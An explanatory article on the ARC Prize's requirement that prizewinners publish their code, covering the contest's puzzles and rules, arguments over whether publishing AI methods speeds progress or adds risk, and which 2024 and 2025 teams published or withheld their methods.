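# The ARC Prize's requirement that winners publish their code

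## What the ARC Prize is and what winners must publish

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest that awards money for computer programs that can solve unfamiliar kinds of visual puzzles. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it in June 2024. The non-profit behind it is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation also known as ARC. The contest runs on Kaggle, a Google-owned website where sponsors post machine-learning problems and pay for the best solutions. To receive any prize money, a team must publish its code and methods for anyone to use. Chollet and Knoop intended this rule to counter the secrecy of the leading AI companies.

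### The puzzles

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a benchmark that Chollet released in 2019. The founders renamed it ARC-AGI for the contest, after "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for an AI as adaptable as a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) wrote in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that she disliked the new name, and that most people in AI barely knew the benchmark existed before the prize.

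Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with an input on the left and the correct output on the right. The same unstated rule turns each input into its output, and every puzzle has a different rule. Greg Kamradt's *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me to run a $1M AI competition* gives an example with three pairs and one hint, to look at where the yellow fills in. Suppose the rule is to colour yellow any empty area that a closed outline surrounds. The three inputs would then show outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the outputs would show the same outlines with yellow inside only the closed ones. The solver then gets a fourth input with new outlines and has to draw the whole output grid.

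A program receives each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, one digit per colour. The contest allows two attempts at each test grid, according to the task description that the competitor Guillermo Barbadillo copied into his notes, *Business Understanding*. An attempt counts only if the whole grid matches the answer exactly.

Chollet designed the puzzles to separate intelligence from skill. He says a system can become skilled at many tasks by storing patterns from its training data, and that most AI benchmarks reward this. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up a new skill from little experience. The puzzles therefore require almost no knowledge beyond what a small child has (objects, counting, symmetry, simple geometry), and each is meant to be new to whoever attempts it. Chollet held back 100 puzzles as a private evaluation set so that they would stay new. The 2024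 contest reused this set from the contests of 2020, 2022 and 2023.

The benchmark fell somewhat short of this design. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize* four weeks after the launch, Knoop said that the best entry in 2020 had solved only about 20% of the puzzles, but that all of that year's entries combined could have solved 40% to 50%, purely by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. Brute force could therefore solve a good part of the hidden set without the quick learning that Chollet wanted to measure.

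Even so, progress was slow. Before the 2024 contest, the best system scored 33% according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet and colleagues, 2024), and 34% according to their announcements. Jack Cole's leading approach used a language model with a little over 200 million parameters, tiny by the standards of the time. Cole first trained it on millions of computer-generated puzzles in the ARC style. He then used test-time training, in which the program briefly retrained the model on each new puzzle's own examples before answering. Chollet said that without this retraining such a model would score 1% or 2%.

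### The launch and the money

Chollet and Knoop announced the contest on 11 June 2024 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *Francois Chollet*. Chollet was already well known for creating Keras, a software library for building neural networks. Knoop had led product engineering at Zapier until 2022, when he left that role to do AI research at the company. He noticed that AI systems were reaching human level on other benchmarks faster and faster while gains on ARC were slowing, and he concluded that the field needed new ideas. He put $1 million of his own money into the prize pool. A day after the launch, about 700 people had entered on Kaggle, and the best score among the first 30 teams was 18%.

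On the podcast, Knoop described a Grand Prize of $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%, and $100,000 in smaller prizes that the organisers would pay out in 2024 whatever happened. Half of the smaller sum was for the highest scores and half for the best paper explaining an approach. The technical report gives the later Grand Prize figure of $600,000. Knoop had said at the launch that the founders would raise the prize if the benchmark survived three months, and by late September the home page of ARC Prize (2024) listed $600,000 for the Grand Prize and $125,000 for the smaller ones. Of the $125,000, the organisers paid $75,000 for papers and $50,000 in Top Score prizes, including $25,000 to the first-placed team.

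On the podcast, Chollet said average people score 85%, which is also the prize's threshold. The next day, the organisers corrected this, saying the figure came from a study of the easier public training puzzles, not the harder evaluation puzzles. They kept the threshold but called it "somewhat arbitrary" and said they had considered setting it as high as 95% to 100%.

### The computing limits

Entrants submitted programs, which Kaggle ran on the hidden puzzles. In 2024 each program could use one P100, an old graphics processor, for at most 12 hours without internet access. This allowed about seven minutes a puzzle. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, estimated that a full run cost roughly $1 for someone who owned the hardware, while Knoop estimated $20 or $30 at rental prices. Labenz also estimated that the processor's 16 gigabytes of memory could hold a model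 of about 8 billion parameters and not much more.

The organisers said they limited computing power because efficiency is part of Chollet's definition of intelligence and because Kaggle was donating the machines. They said they cut off internet access to prevent cheating and to keep the hidden puzzles from leaking. The internet restriction also excluded every leading commercial model, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer their best models only over the internet.

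Entrants could use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gave Meta's Llama 3 as an example of a permitted model, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 as examples of prohibited ones. It also announced a second leaderboard for people who wanted to try the commercial models, which allowed internet access and up to $10,000 of spending per entry but carried no prizes. The organisers checked its scores on a semi-private evaluation set, a new batch of unpublished puzzles that they were willing to expose to outside companies' servers. The leaderboard's first leader, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had GPT-4o write many short programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This method scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o with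 minimal prompting.

### The publication rule

The publication rule became clearer over the contest's first weeks. On the podcast, Knoop said that winners would have to put "the solution or your paper" into the public domain, which could have meant that a paper was enough. The next day, ARC Prize (2024) posted a stricter version that required anyone claiming any prize money to release both methods and code, in a form that others could fully reproduce. In July, Knoop confirmed that this covered the smaller prizes as well as the Grand Prize.

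According to ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024), entries closed on 10 November 2024, and teams then had until 24 November to publish. Only teams that did so could win a prize or keep a place on the final leaderboard. The leaderboard had shown scores on the hidden puzzles for months, so teams knew roughly where they stood before deciding whether to publish. Since 2025, the organisers have required teams to publish before they learn their official private scores.

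The fullest statement of the licence terms is on the 2025 competition page of ARC Prize (2025), and the 2026 page of ARC Prize (2026) repeats it for all three of that year's tracks. It treats a team's own work and borrowed work differently:

- Everything the team wrote itself, code and methods alike, must carry "a permissive public domain license", with CC0 and MIT-0 as the examples. CC0 gives up copyright as far as the law allows. MIT-0 lets anyone use, change and sell the code without even crediting its author.
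- Anything the team took from others must be available under at least an open-source licence that permits public sharing, such as Apache-2.0 or GPLv3. These licences attach conditions. GPLv3, for instance, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code on the same terms.

The division is practical, since a team cannot give away rights that belong to somebody else. But it also means that anyone may use a winner's own contribution without conditions, so a company may copy it into a closed-source product and owe nothing in return.

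The terms are less definite about models. They cover "code and methods" but do not list trained weights or training data, although the reproducibility requirement encourages teams to release those too. Meta distributes Llama 3 under its own licence, which has restrictions that ordinary open-source licences lack, and has not released the model's training data. The organisers nevertheless called Llama 3 open source and let teams build on it. In July 2024 Knoop also agreed with Labenz's summary that entrants could use pretrained models and licensed software as long as they held a suitable licence. A winning team can therefore publish all of its own work and still rely on a model that nobody outside Meta could rebuild.

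### How this differs from an ordinary Kaggle contest

Kaggle sponsors normally want the winning program for themselves. For example, the rules of a contest for the trading firm Optiver, a copy of which is on HeroX, require winners to grant the sponsor a permanent, worldwide licence to use, modify and sell the winning entry and its source code. The licence is non-exclusive, so winners can keep using their code, but the licence clause gives the public no right to it.

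Many competitors share their work even when they don't have to. Packt's *The Kaggle Book*, a handbook for entrants, tells readers to expect many participants to post their strategies and code on the forum once the results are final, and recommends studying them. The earlier ARC contests relied on this custom. It partly worked, since in 2024 the organisers could still run the winning approaches of 2020 and 2022 on their new puzzles. But Knoop complained that without a requirement to share, they knew rather little about what past contestants had done.

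The ARC Prize made the custom of publishing code a condition of payment and scheduled its contests around it. Knoop expected the benchmark to remain unsolved for several years. He planned to pay the smaller prizes each autumn, spend the winter spreading what the best teams had published, and open the next contest with everyone starting from the same point.

### What a team may keep to itself

The rule is only a condition of receiving prize money. A team that turns the money down may keep its code secret, sell it or build a company on it. In 2024 a team that did so lost the prize and its place on the final leaderboard. For a small team with a good score, that could mean giving up $25,000, or $600,000 if it had passed 85%. Either sum is trivial for a large AI company, which had no need to enter anyway, because anyone may download the public puzzles and work on them privately. The 2026 terms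 are somewhat firmer, but they still do not oblige anyone to hand over code. On the page for one of that year's tracks, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026), the organisers say they will remove a prize-eligible team from the competition if it does not publish.

The founders foresaw that someone might solve the benchmark without revealing how. In the update of 12 June 2024, they promised that in such a case "we will keep the prize going until someone openly reproduces the work". A team that later reproduced the result openly could therefore still win the Grand Prize.

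The promise was one sentence in a blog post. It did not specify whether the open solution would have to respect the contest's computing limits, which the secret one had not, or guarantee that the puzzles would stay the same. When nobody won the Grand Prize in 2024, the organisers carried it over and raised it to $700,000, but they also replaced the original puzzles with a new set, ARC-AGI-2. From March 2025, a team could no longer win the Grand Prize by reaching 85% on the 2019 benchmark with an open solution.

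## The arguments for and against compulsory publication

Chollet and Knoop require winners to publish because they think secrecy is slowing the search for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they want to speed up. The opposing argument is that publishing a way to make AI more capable makes it permanently available to everyone, including people who will misuse it. Most of that argument is about AI research in general rather than the contest. ARC Prize answered the most common complaints from its first day, which were that entrants had too little computing power, that $1 million was too little money, and that solving the puzzles would not matter; none was about danger from the published code.

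### Why the founders want methods published

The founders' argument for compulsory publication starts with the leading companies' secrecy. In the launch interview with Patel, Knoop complained that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini gave no technical detail. Chollet said that only four years earlier, researchers had openly shared all the state-of-the-art results. He added that the big labs had also tried the ARC puzzles, done badly and published nothing, so outsiders could not learn from the failures either.

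Knoop also argues that openness produced the technology these companies now sell. He gave the history in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, a podcast interview from two weeks after the launch. Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google published a way for neural networks to turn one sequence of words into another. A researcher from Jacobs University in Germany helped improve it. Google researchers built on that work to create the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Alec Radford and Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, used the transformer for the first GPT models. Knoop said this progress, which took six or seven years, could only have happened because of open sharing.

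He believes AGI still needs new ideas of this kind, and that many people will find them sooner than a few companies would. He thought most of the companies were privately working on new approaches while telling the public that bigger models would be enough, but he expected the breakthrough on ARC to come from an outsider. About 300 teams had entered the 2023 contest, and as far as he knew almost all were individuals or people from outside AI research, with backgrounds such as mechanical engineering, physics and video-game programming.

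Knoop thought a prize suited this situation because one person or a small team could have the crucial idea, and others could quickly check it and build on it. If the team doesn't publish, competitors can't do this and may spend the next year rediscovering what the best team already knows, so the founders wanted everyone to start each contest from the best published method. The Foundation held the same view a year later, when ARC Prize (2025) quoted Knoop as saying, "We are idea-constrained for AGI."

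Chollet told Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said it had caused the other leading labs to stop publishing, and had started excitement about language models that drew money and researchers away from everything else. As evidence, he recalled that progress had been faster in 2015 and 2016, with perhaps a thousand times fewer researchers, because they explored more directions.

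Chollet's estimate of the delay seems to be a guess. He gave no calculation and did not say how much of the delay came from each cause, although a publication rule directly addresses only the first. The claim also became harder to defend within months, when the organisers themselves measured a sudden leap in performance on the puzzles in December 2024 by an early version of OpenAI's o3, a closed model.

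### What the founders have said about risk

*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Chollet told Patel the goal of ARC was to "accelerate progress towards AGI". The post doubts that AGI is near and responds fairly mildly. Chollet thinks language models are a detour, so he may only have meant getting research back on course. But the post adds that anyone looking for a route to AGI has to face a question from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: what happens if we succeed?

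Chollet had given part of an answer in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which argued that an AI could not rapidly improve itself into a superintelligence because intelligence depends heavily on its surroundings and bottlenecks slow down any system that improves itself. He has said less about risk in connection with the prize. In January 2025, he and Knoop wrote in a foreword for ARC Prize (2025) that, unlike most benchmarks for leading models, theirs was meant to inspire progress rather than measure AI risk.

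In the Sequoia interview, Knoop called the fear of a catastrophe from superintelligence a "mythical story" based on theory rather than empirical evidence. He acknowledged the argument that the risk might be high enough to justify a pause, but he thought a pause would cut off good futures far too early, since a useful AGI might never arrive without more new ideas. He expects AGI to come in steps, with time after each one for society to see what the systems can do and to rule out some uses. In the interview for The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz raised the possibility of runaway progress if AI could design better AI. Knoop replied that policymakers should not rely on hypothetical futures, and predicted that people would first use AGI to make existing AI products reliable, a use he called "very boring".

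He took this view into politics. In September 2024 he signed an *Open Letter* asking California's governor to veto SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. The letter argued that the bill would stifle open-source AI, and the governor vetoed it. The Foundation's policy papers discuss risk only briefly. In a submission to the White House, ARC Prize (2025) suggested joint working groups on subjects such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Neither that submission nor the Foundation's later statement on the government's AI Action Plan discusses whether publishing AI methods could do harm.

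Knoop's preference for a wait-and-see approach suits a commercial product better than a contest entry. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off when regulators object. But under the publication rule, anyone might already have a copy of the winning code by the time regulators have seen enough to form a view.

### What publication could put into circulation

The founders' hopes for the contest make this problem more serious. The day after the launch, they compared a solution to the discovery of the transformer and said they expected it to be "much more important". Knoop guessed that it would take a model with about 7 billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code. Labenz had found the contest's graphics processor on sale for about $300. If all of this were right, the winner would be irreversibly releasing something more important than the transformer, in a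 form that a hobbyist could run and under a licence that gives up control over it.

Labenz worried about what kind of system would win. Before language models became dominant, safety researchers had feared small, highly capable problem-solvers that would pursue a goal without understanding human values well enough to know when to stop. Labenz thought that models such as Claude show some understanding of values and ethics, but guessed that a program able to solve ARC puzzles for a cent each would have no room for it. He hoped the winner would be a hybrid, with the problem-solver inside a larger system that understood what people want, though he noted that this would not fit the contest's rules.

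Labenz praised the ARC Prize but worried about the kind of system that might win it. He did not connect this worry with publication, but the publication rule would make the problem harder to contain. Even if one developer built a safe hybrid around the winning program, everyone else would be free to run the program on its own.

Deliberate misuse is a more remote worry. A program that recolours grids harms nobody, so an attacker would have to apply its learning method to something else. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, proposes a general test of whether a publication helps attackers more than it helps defenders. The answer depends partly on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether a good defence exists. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the manufacturer can usually issue a patch, so publication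 often favours the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same holds for their field, where there may be nothing to patch.

Defenders of openness reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this test to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and found existing research too thin to show how much risk such models added. They were writing about finished models, which people can misuse directly, and which were much weaker than those of 2026. For the ARC Prize, the reply is convincing when a winning entry combines techniques already public, but much less so for the breakthrough the founders hope for, which would be valuable because nobody else had it.

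Open publication may also help safety researchers. Joseph Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter against SB 1047, wrote that open-source models are essential for AI research, including safety research. Outsiders can examine a published program, find its faults and check its developer's claims. A contest could get some of this benefit by giving the code to selected reviewers, but the ARC Prize requires full public release regardless of what the code does.

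### Time for safety work and concentration of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes the best-known argument that openness could leave less time for safety work. A developer two years ahead of its rivals can spend a year testing its system and still be first. If everybody has the same methods, the lead may shrink to a few weeks, and any developer that stops to test will fall behind. Publication can therefore push even careful developers to test less.

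Bostrom expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. He worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities when someone is close to building very advanced AI. The ARC Prize requires openness about code and science. Whether his warning applies to it now depends on how close anyone is to building such AI, and on whether anything from the contest can reduce the leaders' advantage.

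The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related point in *AI #197* (December 2026). That week, US agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, because of recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz warned that AI would keep gaining abilities nobody had planned for. He thought the consequences could be terrifying, especially if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. He was writing about AI in general, but on this view a contest that tries to help everyone else catch up would add to the danger.

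The usual answer is that a large lead for a few companies is itself dangerous. Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, accuses a handful of companies of using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. Fortune (2024) reported a similar complaint from critics of SB 1047, who said the bill could leave control of AI with a few rich companies. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, dismissed this as nonsense. Bostrom also accepted that openness might make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of AI.

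Duncan's other great worry is cheap, AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure, which wider access to capable AI could make worse. A person can reasonably fear both a few companies having too much power and many people having dangerous tools. Someone with both fears would probably want to know what a particular method does before deciding whether to publish it, but a team that wants the ARC Prize's money has to publish regardless.

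### Whether closed labs would gain the most

Critics can also accept the founders' aim but doubt that the rule serves it. The leading companies could use whatever winners publish in their own models and publish nothing in return, which the licence terms allow. The companies also have far more computing power than the contestants, so they may get more out of a new idea than its inventors can.

Knoop's history of the transformer supports this objection as well as his own argument. Google published the transformer, OpenAI built its GPT models on it, and OpenAI later released GPT-4 without explaining how it worked. Companies can also hire the people who develop an idea. Knoop told Sequoia that he had seen a handful of people online offer a million-dollar job to anyone who solved ARC. He welcomed the offers as publicity, but an employer would also gain the winner's experience and half-finished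 ideas, which the published code does not contain.

The small size of the prize adds to the difficulty. One of the first complaints was that $1 million was tiny compared with the value of a real step towards AGI. The organisers reasonably answered that a small sum could attract a lot of attention, but a team with a very valuable method still has the most to lose by giving it away. The rule may therefore work best for methods with little commercial value.

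Foreign competitors, including Chinese companies, may also copy the winners' published code on the same terms as anyone else. Yet the Foundation's White House submission warned that American firms could suffer if China led in AI benchmarks. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some US officials worried that China was benefiting from American openness, but that the administration's plan still supported open models, partly because businesses and researchers around the world might come to depend on them.

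The ARC researchers Nicky Case and Nora Danger would be glad to see large companies borrow their ideas. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), presents AlexNot, which tackles ARC puzzles without a neural network by searching for a short program that accounts for the examples. A person can read every step of its reasoning. Each puzzle takes about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costs $0.000035. Case and Danger released the paper and code under CC0. They argue that methods like this could make AI more secure and weaken the concentration of power, since people already own the hardware to run them. They also sketch ways for language models to turn themselves into partly symbolic systems that would suit companies' commercial interests.

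If that worked, a closed lab that copied the method might end up with a model that was easier to check. AlexNot is so far a proof of concept that solved only 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles. Case and Danger got a much better result on the contest leaderboard by combining it with a neural network, but the network brings back some of the unreadable reasoning that AlexNot avoids. Low costs also help careless and hostile users as much as anyone else. The argument therefore supports publishing readable methods, but the ARC Prize requires winners to publish unreadable ones too.

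### Where the two sides part

Four disagreements account for most of the dispute:

- **Whether faster progress is good.** Suppose Chollet is right that secrecy and hype delayed AGI by five to ten years. He regards this as a loss, but someone who wants more time for safety work would regard it as a gain. Evidence that the publication rule speeds up research would therefore strengthen the founders' case in their own eyes and weaken it in their critics' eyes.
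- **Whether ideas or computing power are scarce.** The founders' case depends on ideas being scarce, because a contest can spread ideas but cannot give everyone a data centre. Knoop admitted that he did not know how much computing power ARC would require, and said that the leading entries were already using all the time they had. The organisers also expected that researchers would have to "build and scale the discovery" after someone solved the puzzles.
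- **Who gains most from a published method.** This depends on the method. One that works well on a single cheap processor and improves little on a larger one would mostly help students, small companies and hobbyists, along with any criminals among them. One that keeps improving with more computing power would mostly help the companies that have the most of it.
- **Whether someone would soon find the method anyway.** In the Sequoia interview, the host Sonya Huang said that the big labs were already trying to combine language models with extra computation at the time of answering. Greenblatt had just published a method of that general kind for ARC, and Knoop thought it might be at the frontier of the field. If the labs were about to get there themselves, publication did little harm, but it also did little to speed up the frontier. The founders cannot easily argue both that the contest produces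 ideas the world would otherwise lack and that publishing those ideas adds no risk. They could still say that the labs would have found the same ideas and kept them secret, in which case the main effect of publication is to let everyone else catch up.

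## What teams published and withheld in the 2024 competition

Every prizewinner in the 2024 contest published its code, but the team with the highest score did not. ARC Prize (2024) reported in its winners' announcement that 1,430 teams made 17,789 entries and that the best score on the private evaluation set rose from 33% to 55.5%. No team reached the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. The prize stayed unclaimed until December 2026, according to the eventual winner's press release, APA-OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

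MindsAI, which scored 55.5%, kept its code secret and won nothing. The Top Score prizes went to five teams behind it:

| Team | Private score | Prize | Released for the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | 55.5% | none | nothing |
| the ARChitects | 53.5% | $25,000 | code and paper |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 40% | $10,000 | code and paper |
| alijs | 40% | $5,000 | code |
| William Wu | 37% | $5,000 | code |
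| PoohAI | 37% | $5,000 | code and paper |

A lot depended on the ARChitects. If they had also withheld their code, the best winning entry would have scored only 40%.

### Why MindsAI kept its code

MindsAI's members were Jack Cole, Mohamed Osman and Michael Hodel. Cole's small language model had led the benchmark before the contest. In July 2024, ARC Prize congratulated the team in *Community Newsletter 3* on being the first to pass 40%. At that point only six teams had beaten the open-source sample programs that any entrant could copy.

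The team's reasons for withholding its code are known only second-hand. Osman discussed the decision on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to VoiceRank's summary of the episode, he explained why $25,000 was not enough to justify sharing the team's full pipeline. Metacast's listing for the episode, *Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), is dated 22 March 2025 and includes a segment on Tufa Labs acquiring MindsAI. Tufa Labs, a new AI research lab in Zurich, sponsored the episode. It is unclear whether Tufa Labs and MindsAI were already in talks in November 2024, when MindsAI had to decide whether to publish.

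MindsAI could see from the live leaderboard that keeping its code secret would cost it the $25,000 first prize but not the $600,000 Grand Prize. It also gave up any chance at the $50,000 award for the best paper. Publishing would have given its rivals the best available method just before the next attempt at the Grand Prize. If a team thought secrecy would raise its chance of winning $600,000 the following year by 5 percentage points, secrecy would be worth $30,000 on average, more than the first prize, even if the method had no commercial value. There is no evidence that MindsAI made this calculation, but any leading team well short of the 85% needed for the Grand Prize faced the same choice.

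Its decision moved everyone else up a place. The ARChitects received $25,000 instead of $10,000, Barbadillo $10,000 instead of $5,000, and PoohAI $5,000 instead of nothing.

ARC Prize acknowledged that its incentive for publishing was "not quite compatible" with well-funded startups, and cited MindsAI as evidence. It knew of at least seven such startups that had shifted their priorities to work on the benchmark. This supports the objection that a modest prize works best for methods with little commercial value.

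MindsAI did share some of its work. Cole had described test-time training before the contest, and the team discussed its approach in a podcast interview that summer. Hodel had released RE-ARC, software that generates new examples of the public training puzzles, and the ARChitects trained their model on its output.

Cole and Osman later described the method in detail in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). They used LongT5, a Google language model, and trained it on computer code, language tasks and artificial puzzles. The program solved several transformed copies of each puzzle, reversed the transformations and took a vote among the answers. This multiplied accuracy on the private set by 2.6, and test-time training multiplied it by a further 3. They reported a score of 58% for the final version, slightly above the official result.

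The paper does not fully replace the missing code. Cole and Osman wrote that one type of puzzle generator they described supplied only part of their training data, and that they included it to illustrate their ideas. Anyone rebuilding the 2024 entry from such a description would have to work out much of the method again.

### How the winning entry worked

The ARChitects (Daniel Franzen, Jan Disselhoff and David Hartmann) also relied on test-time training. They finished two percentage points behind MindsAI. They published their code and a short paper in 2024, followed by a fuller paper, *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025). They trained an open-weight Nvidia model with 8 billion parameters in advance on ARC-style puzzles. The program did the rest of the work on Kaggle's machines, after it had received the hidden puzzles.

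Test-time training turns the puzzle a program has to solve into many practice puzzles. Cole and Osman explain that if a puzzle has three example pairs, their system hides the output of one, has the model predict it from the other two, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answer more likely. It can also rotate or mirror all the grids, swap the colours consistently and reorder the examples. With eight orientations and four colours chosen from ten, three example pairs could yield more than 100,000 practice puzzles. This gives the model a lot of practice with one unfamiliar rule from very little data. The ARChitects retrained their model on many hidden puzzles together in 2024, but separately for each puzzle a year later.

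The retrained model then wrote possible answers one cell at a time, assigning a probability to every colour that might come next. Because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong, the ARChitects' program searched through alternatives instead of always taking the most likely colour. It followed one series of choices, multiplied their probabilities, and turned back when the product fell below 17%. At that cutoff, at most five complete grids can survive for any one version of a puzzle, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. The program also stored its intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them each time it turned back.

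To choose between the surviving grids, the program transformed the puzzle and each candidate answer in eight ways, used the model to assign the answer a probability each time, and multiplied the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grid A gets 60%, 50% and 2% on three versions of a puzzle, while grid B gets 30%, 40% and 40%. Grid A has the slightly higher average, but its product is 0.6% and grid B's is 4.8%, so the program ranks B higher. A wrong answer may get a high probability in one version, but it is less likely to get one in every version.

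In the 2025 paper's impact statement, the team wrote that the work had many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML, the machine-learning conference where they presented the paper, suggests this wording to authors, so it is weak evidence of whether the team had considered the risks of publishing.

### The ARChitects' unpublished model

The ARChitects had a better model than the one they published. After the 2025 contest, they disclosed that they had made a late entry in 2024 that scored 56.5%, higher than MindsAI's result. The entry did not count, and they did not publish the model. They said this gave them a "kickstart" in 2025.

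The publication rule applied only to the prize-winning entry, so the ARChitects could keep this later model private. They had improved it by training it longer and on more data, including ARC-Heavy, a large set of artificial puzzles that researchers at Cornell University had made public in the last days of the contest.

With further improvements, the team's older approach briefly topped the 2025 leaderboard on 21 July. The team then decided that this approach could not handle some of the new puzzles and switched to a different kind of language model, which fills in and revises the whole grid instead of writing it cell by cell. That entry came second. The team also published a long list of things that had not worked, which Chollet had complained the big labs never did for their own failures on ARC.

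### The prize-winning papers

The contest's largest payment in 2024, $50,000, went to Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues, mostly at Cornell, for a paper comparing two ways of solving a puzzle. One model wrote a program that turned the inputs into the outputs, and the other produced the answer directly. The organisers explained in ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the two models solved different kinds of puzzles even with the same architecture and training data, which is a good reason to combine them.

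Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT won $20,000 for a study of test-time training. They found that the technique made a language model up to six times as accurate on ARC puzzles, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 53% on the public evaluation puzzles. They released the paper in November 2024, the same month MindsAI decided to withhold its code, so a detailed account of test-time training, MindsAI's central technique, became public anyway.

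Clément Bonnet and Matthew Macfarlane took third place and $5,000. Their neural network represents possible rules as points in a mathematical space. For each new puzzle, it searches that space for the point that best reproduces the examples.

It is hard to know how much of this work the prize caused. University researchers normally publish their results without being paid extra to, although the contest may have led them to work on the benchmark or to release more of their code and data.

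### What people could do with commercial models

The offline contest excluded commercial models, so its results showed only what people could do with open ones. If the closed labs had been far ahead, their models might have solved most of the puzzles while the Grand Prize remained unclaimed. ARC Prize could partly check this with its second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which allowed internet access and far more computing power.

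Jeremy Berman, co-founder of a startup called Params, had the best score there, 53.6%. His program prompted Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Python functions that might solve a puzzle. It tested the functions on the examples, kept the best ones and prompted Claude for variations on them, trying up to 500 functions per puzzle. Claude scored only 14% without this process. The Cornell and MIT researchers combined their methods and came second with 47.5%. They used a model they had trained themselves, so their result shows how much extra computing power could improve an open approach.

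Berman's score on the second leaderboard was almost the same as the ARChitects' 53.5%, even though that leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times the contest's computing budget. The comparison is rough because the two leaderboards used different hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize warned might not be equally difficult. Still, access to the commercial models of autumn 2024 gave outsiders no clear advantage. The near-tie ended later in December, when OpenAI revealed o3.

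Berman, the university researchers and Greenblatt all published the code for their ARC-AGI-Pub entries without receiving prize money for doing so. Some benefited in other ways. For example, ARC Prize advertised Berman's startup in its post about his result. Other people can't use Berman's code as independently as the ARChitects' code, because it needs a model that Anthropic controls.

### The 2025 change to the rule

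In 2024, MindsAI kept its code private and still received an official result. The organisers took it off the list of winners but reported its 55.5% score in a note underneath. For 2025, they required teams to publish their code before receiving their official scores on the private set. Before publishing, teams could see only their scores on the semi-private set.

A leading team could refuse to publish, but it would not get an official private score to show investors or customers. A team that did publish could not be sure what it would win. The ARChitects' best score on the live leaderboard was 21.67%, but they scored 16.53% on the private set. MindsAI fell from 15.42% to 12.64%. With drops of this size, a team showing 87% on the leaderboard could have released its code and then missed the Grand Prize.

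The new rule did not remove the problem that MindsAI had exposed. Teams could still estimate their rank from the live leaderboard, and those scoring below 85% could see that they were competing for a first prize of $25,000. A startup that valued its method at more than $25,000 had no financial reason to publish it.

On the 2025 competition page, ARC Prize said it had changed how it reported scores to reduce overfitting, in which teams tune their programs too closely to the test puzzles. It presented the earlier publication deadline as a stronger open-source requirement, in keeping with its mission to make the best solutions available to all researchers. The page did not mention MindsAI.

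MindsAI, by then part of Tufa Labs, published its 2025 entry and came third. It won $5,000, a fifth of what it had turned down a year earlier. ARC Prize (2025) reported that all the winning solutions were open source. The team's reasons for publishing are unclear. The new rule may have influenced the team, but it also had less to protect, since it was well behind the leaders and had described much of its method in June.

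### Giotto.ai

Another startup, Lausanne-based Giotto.ai, led for much of the 2025 contest but did not appear among the winners. It was first in an interim table from ARC Prize with 27.08%, about ten points ahead of the ARChitects. The eventual winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set.

Neither Giotto.ai nor ARC Prize seems to have explained publicly why the company won nothing. A lower final score is unlikely to be the whole reason, because Barbadillo took fifth place with 6.53%, and Giotto.ai would have had to lose more than 20 points to finish behind him. The company may have withdrawn, failed an eligibility check, or refused to publish its code.

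Giotto.ai did have a business to protect. The company described its technology as proprietary and announced a partnership with the Swiss defence company RUAG in a press release carried by the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. It began offering an AI system to businesses in May 2026 and launched a free online version in July, according to ICTjournal's *La start-up romande Giotto.ai déploie une version cloud gratuite de son IA* (2026).

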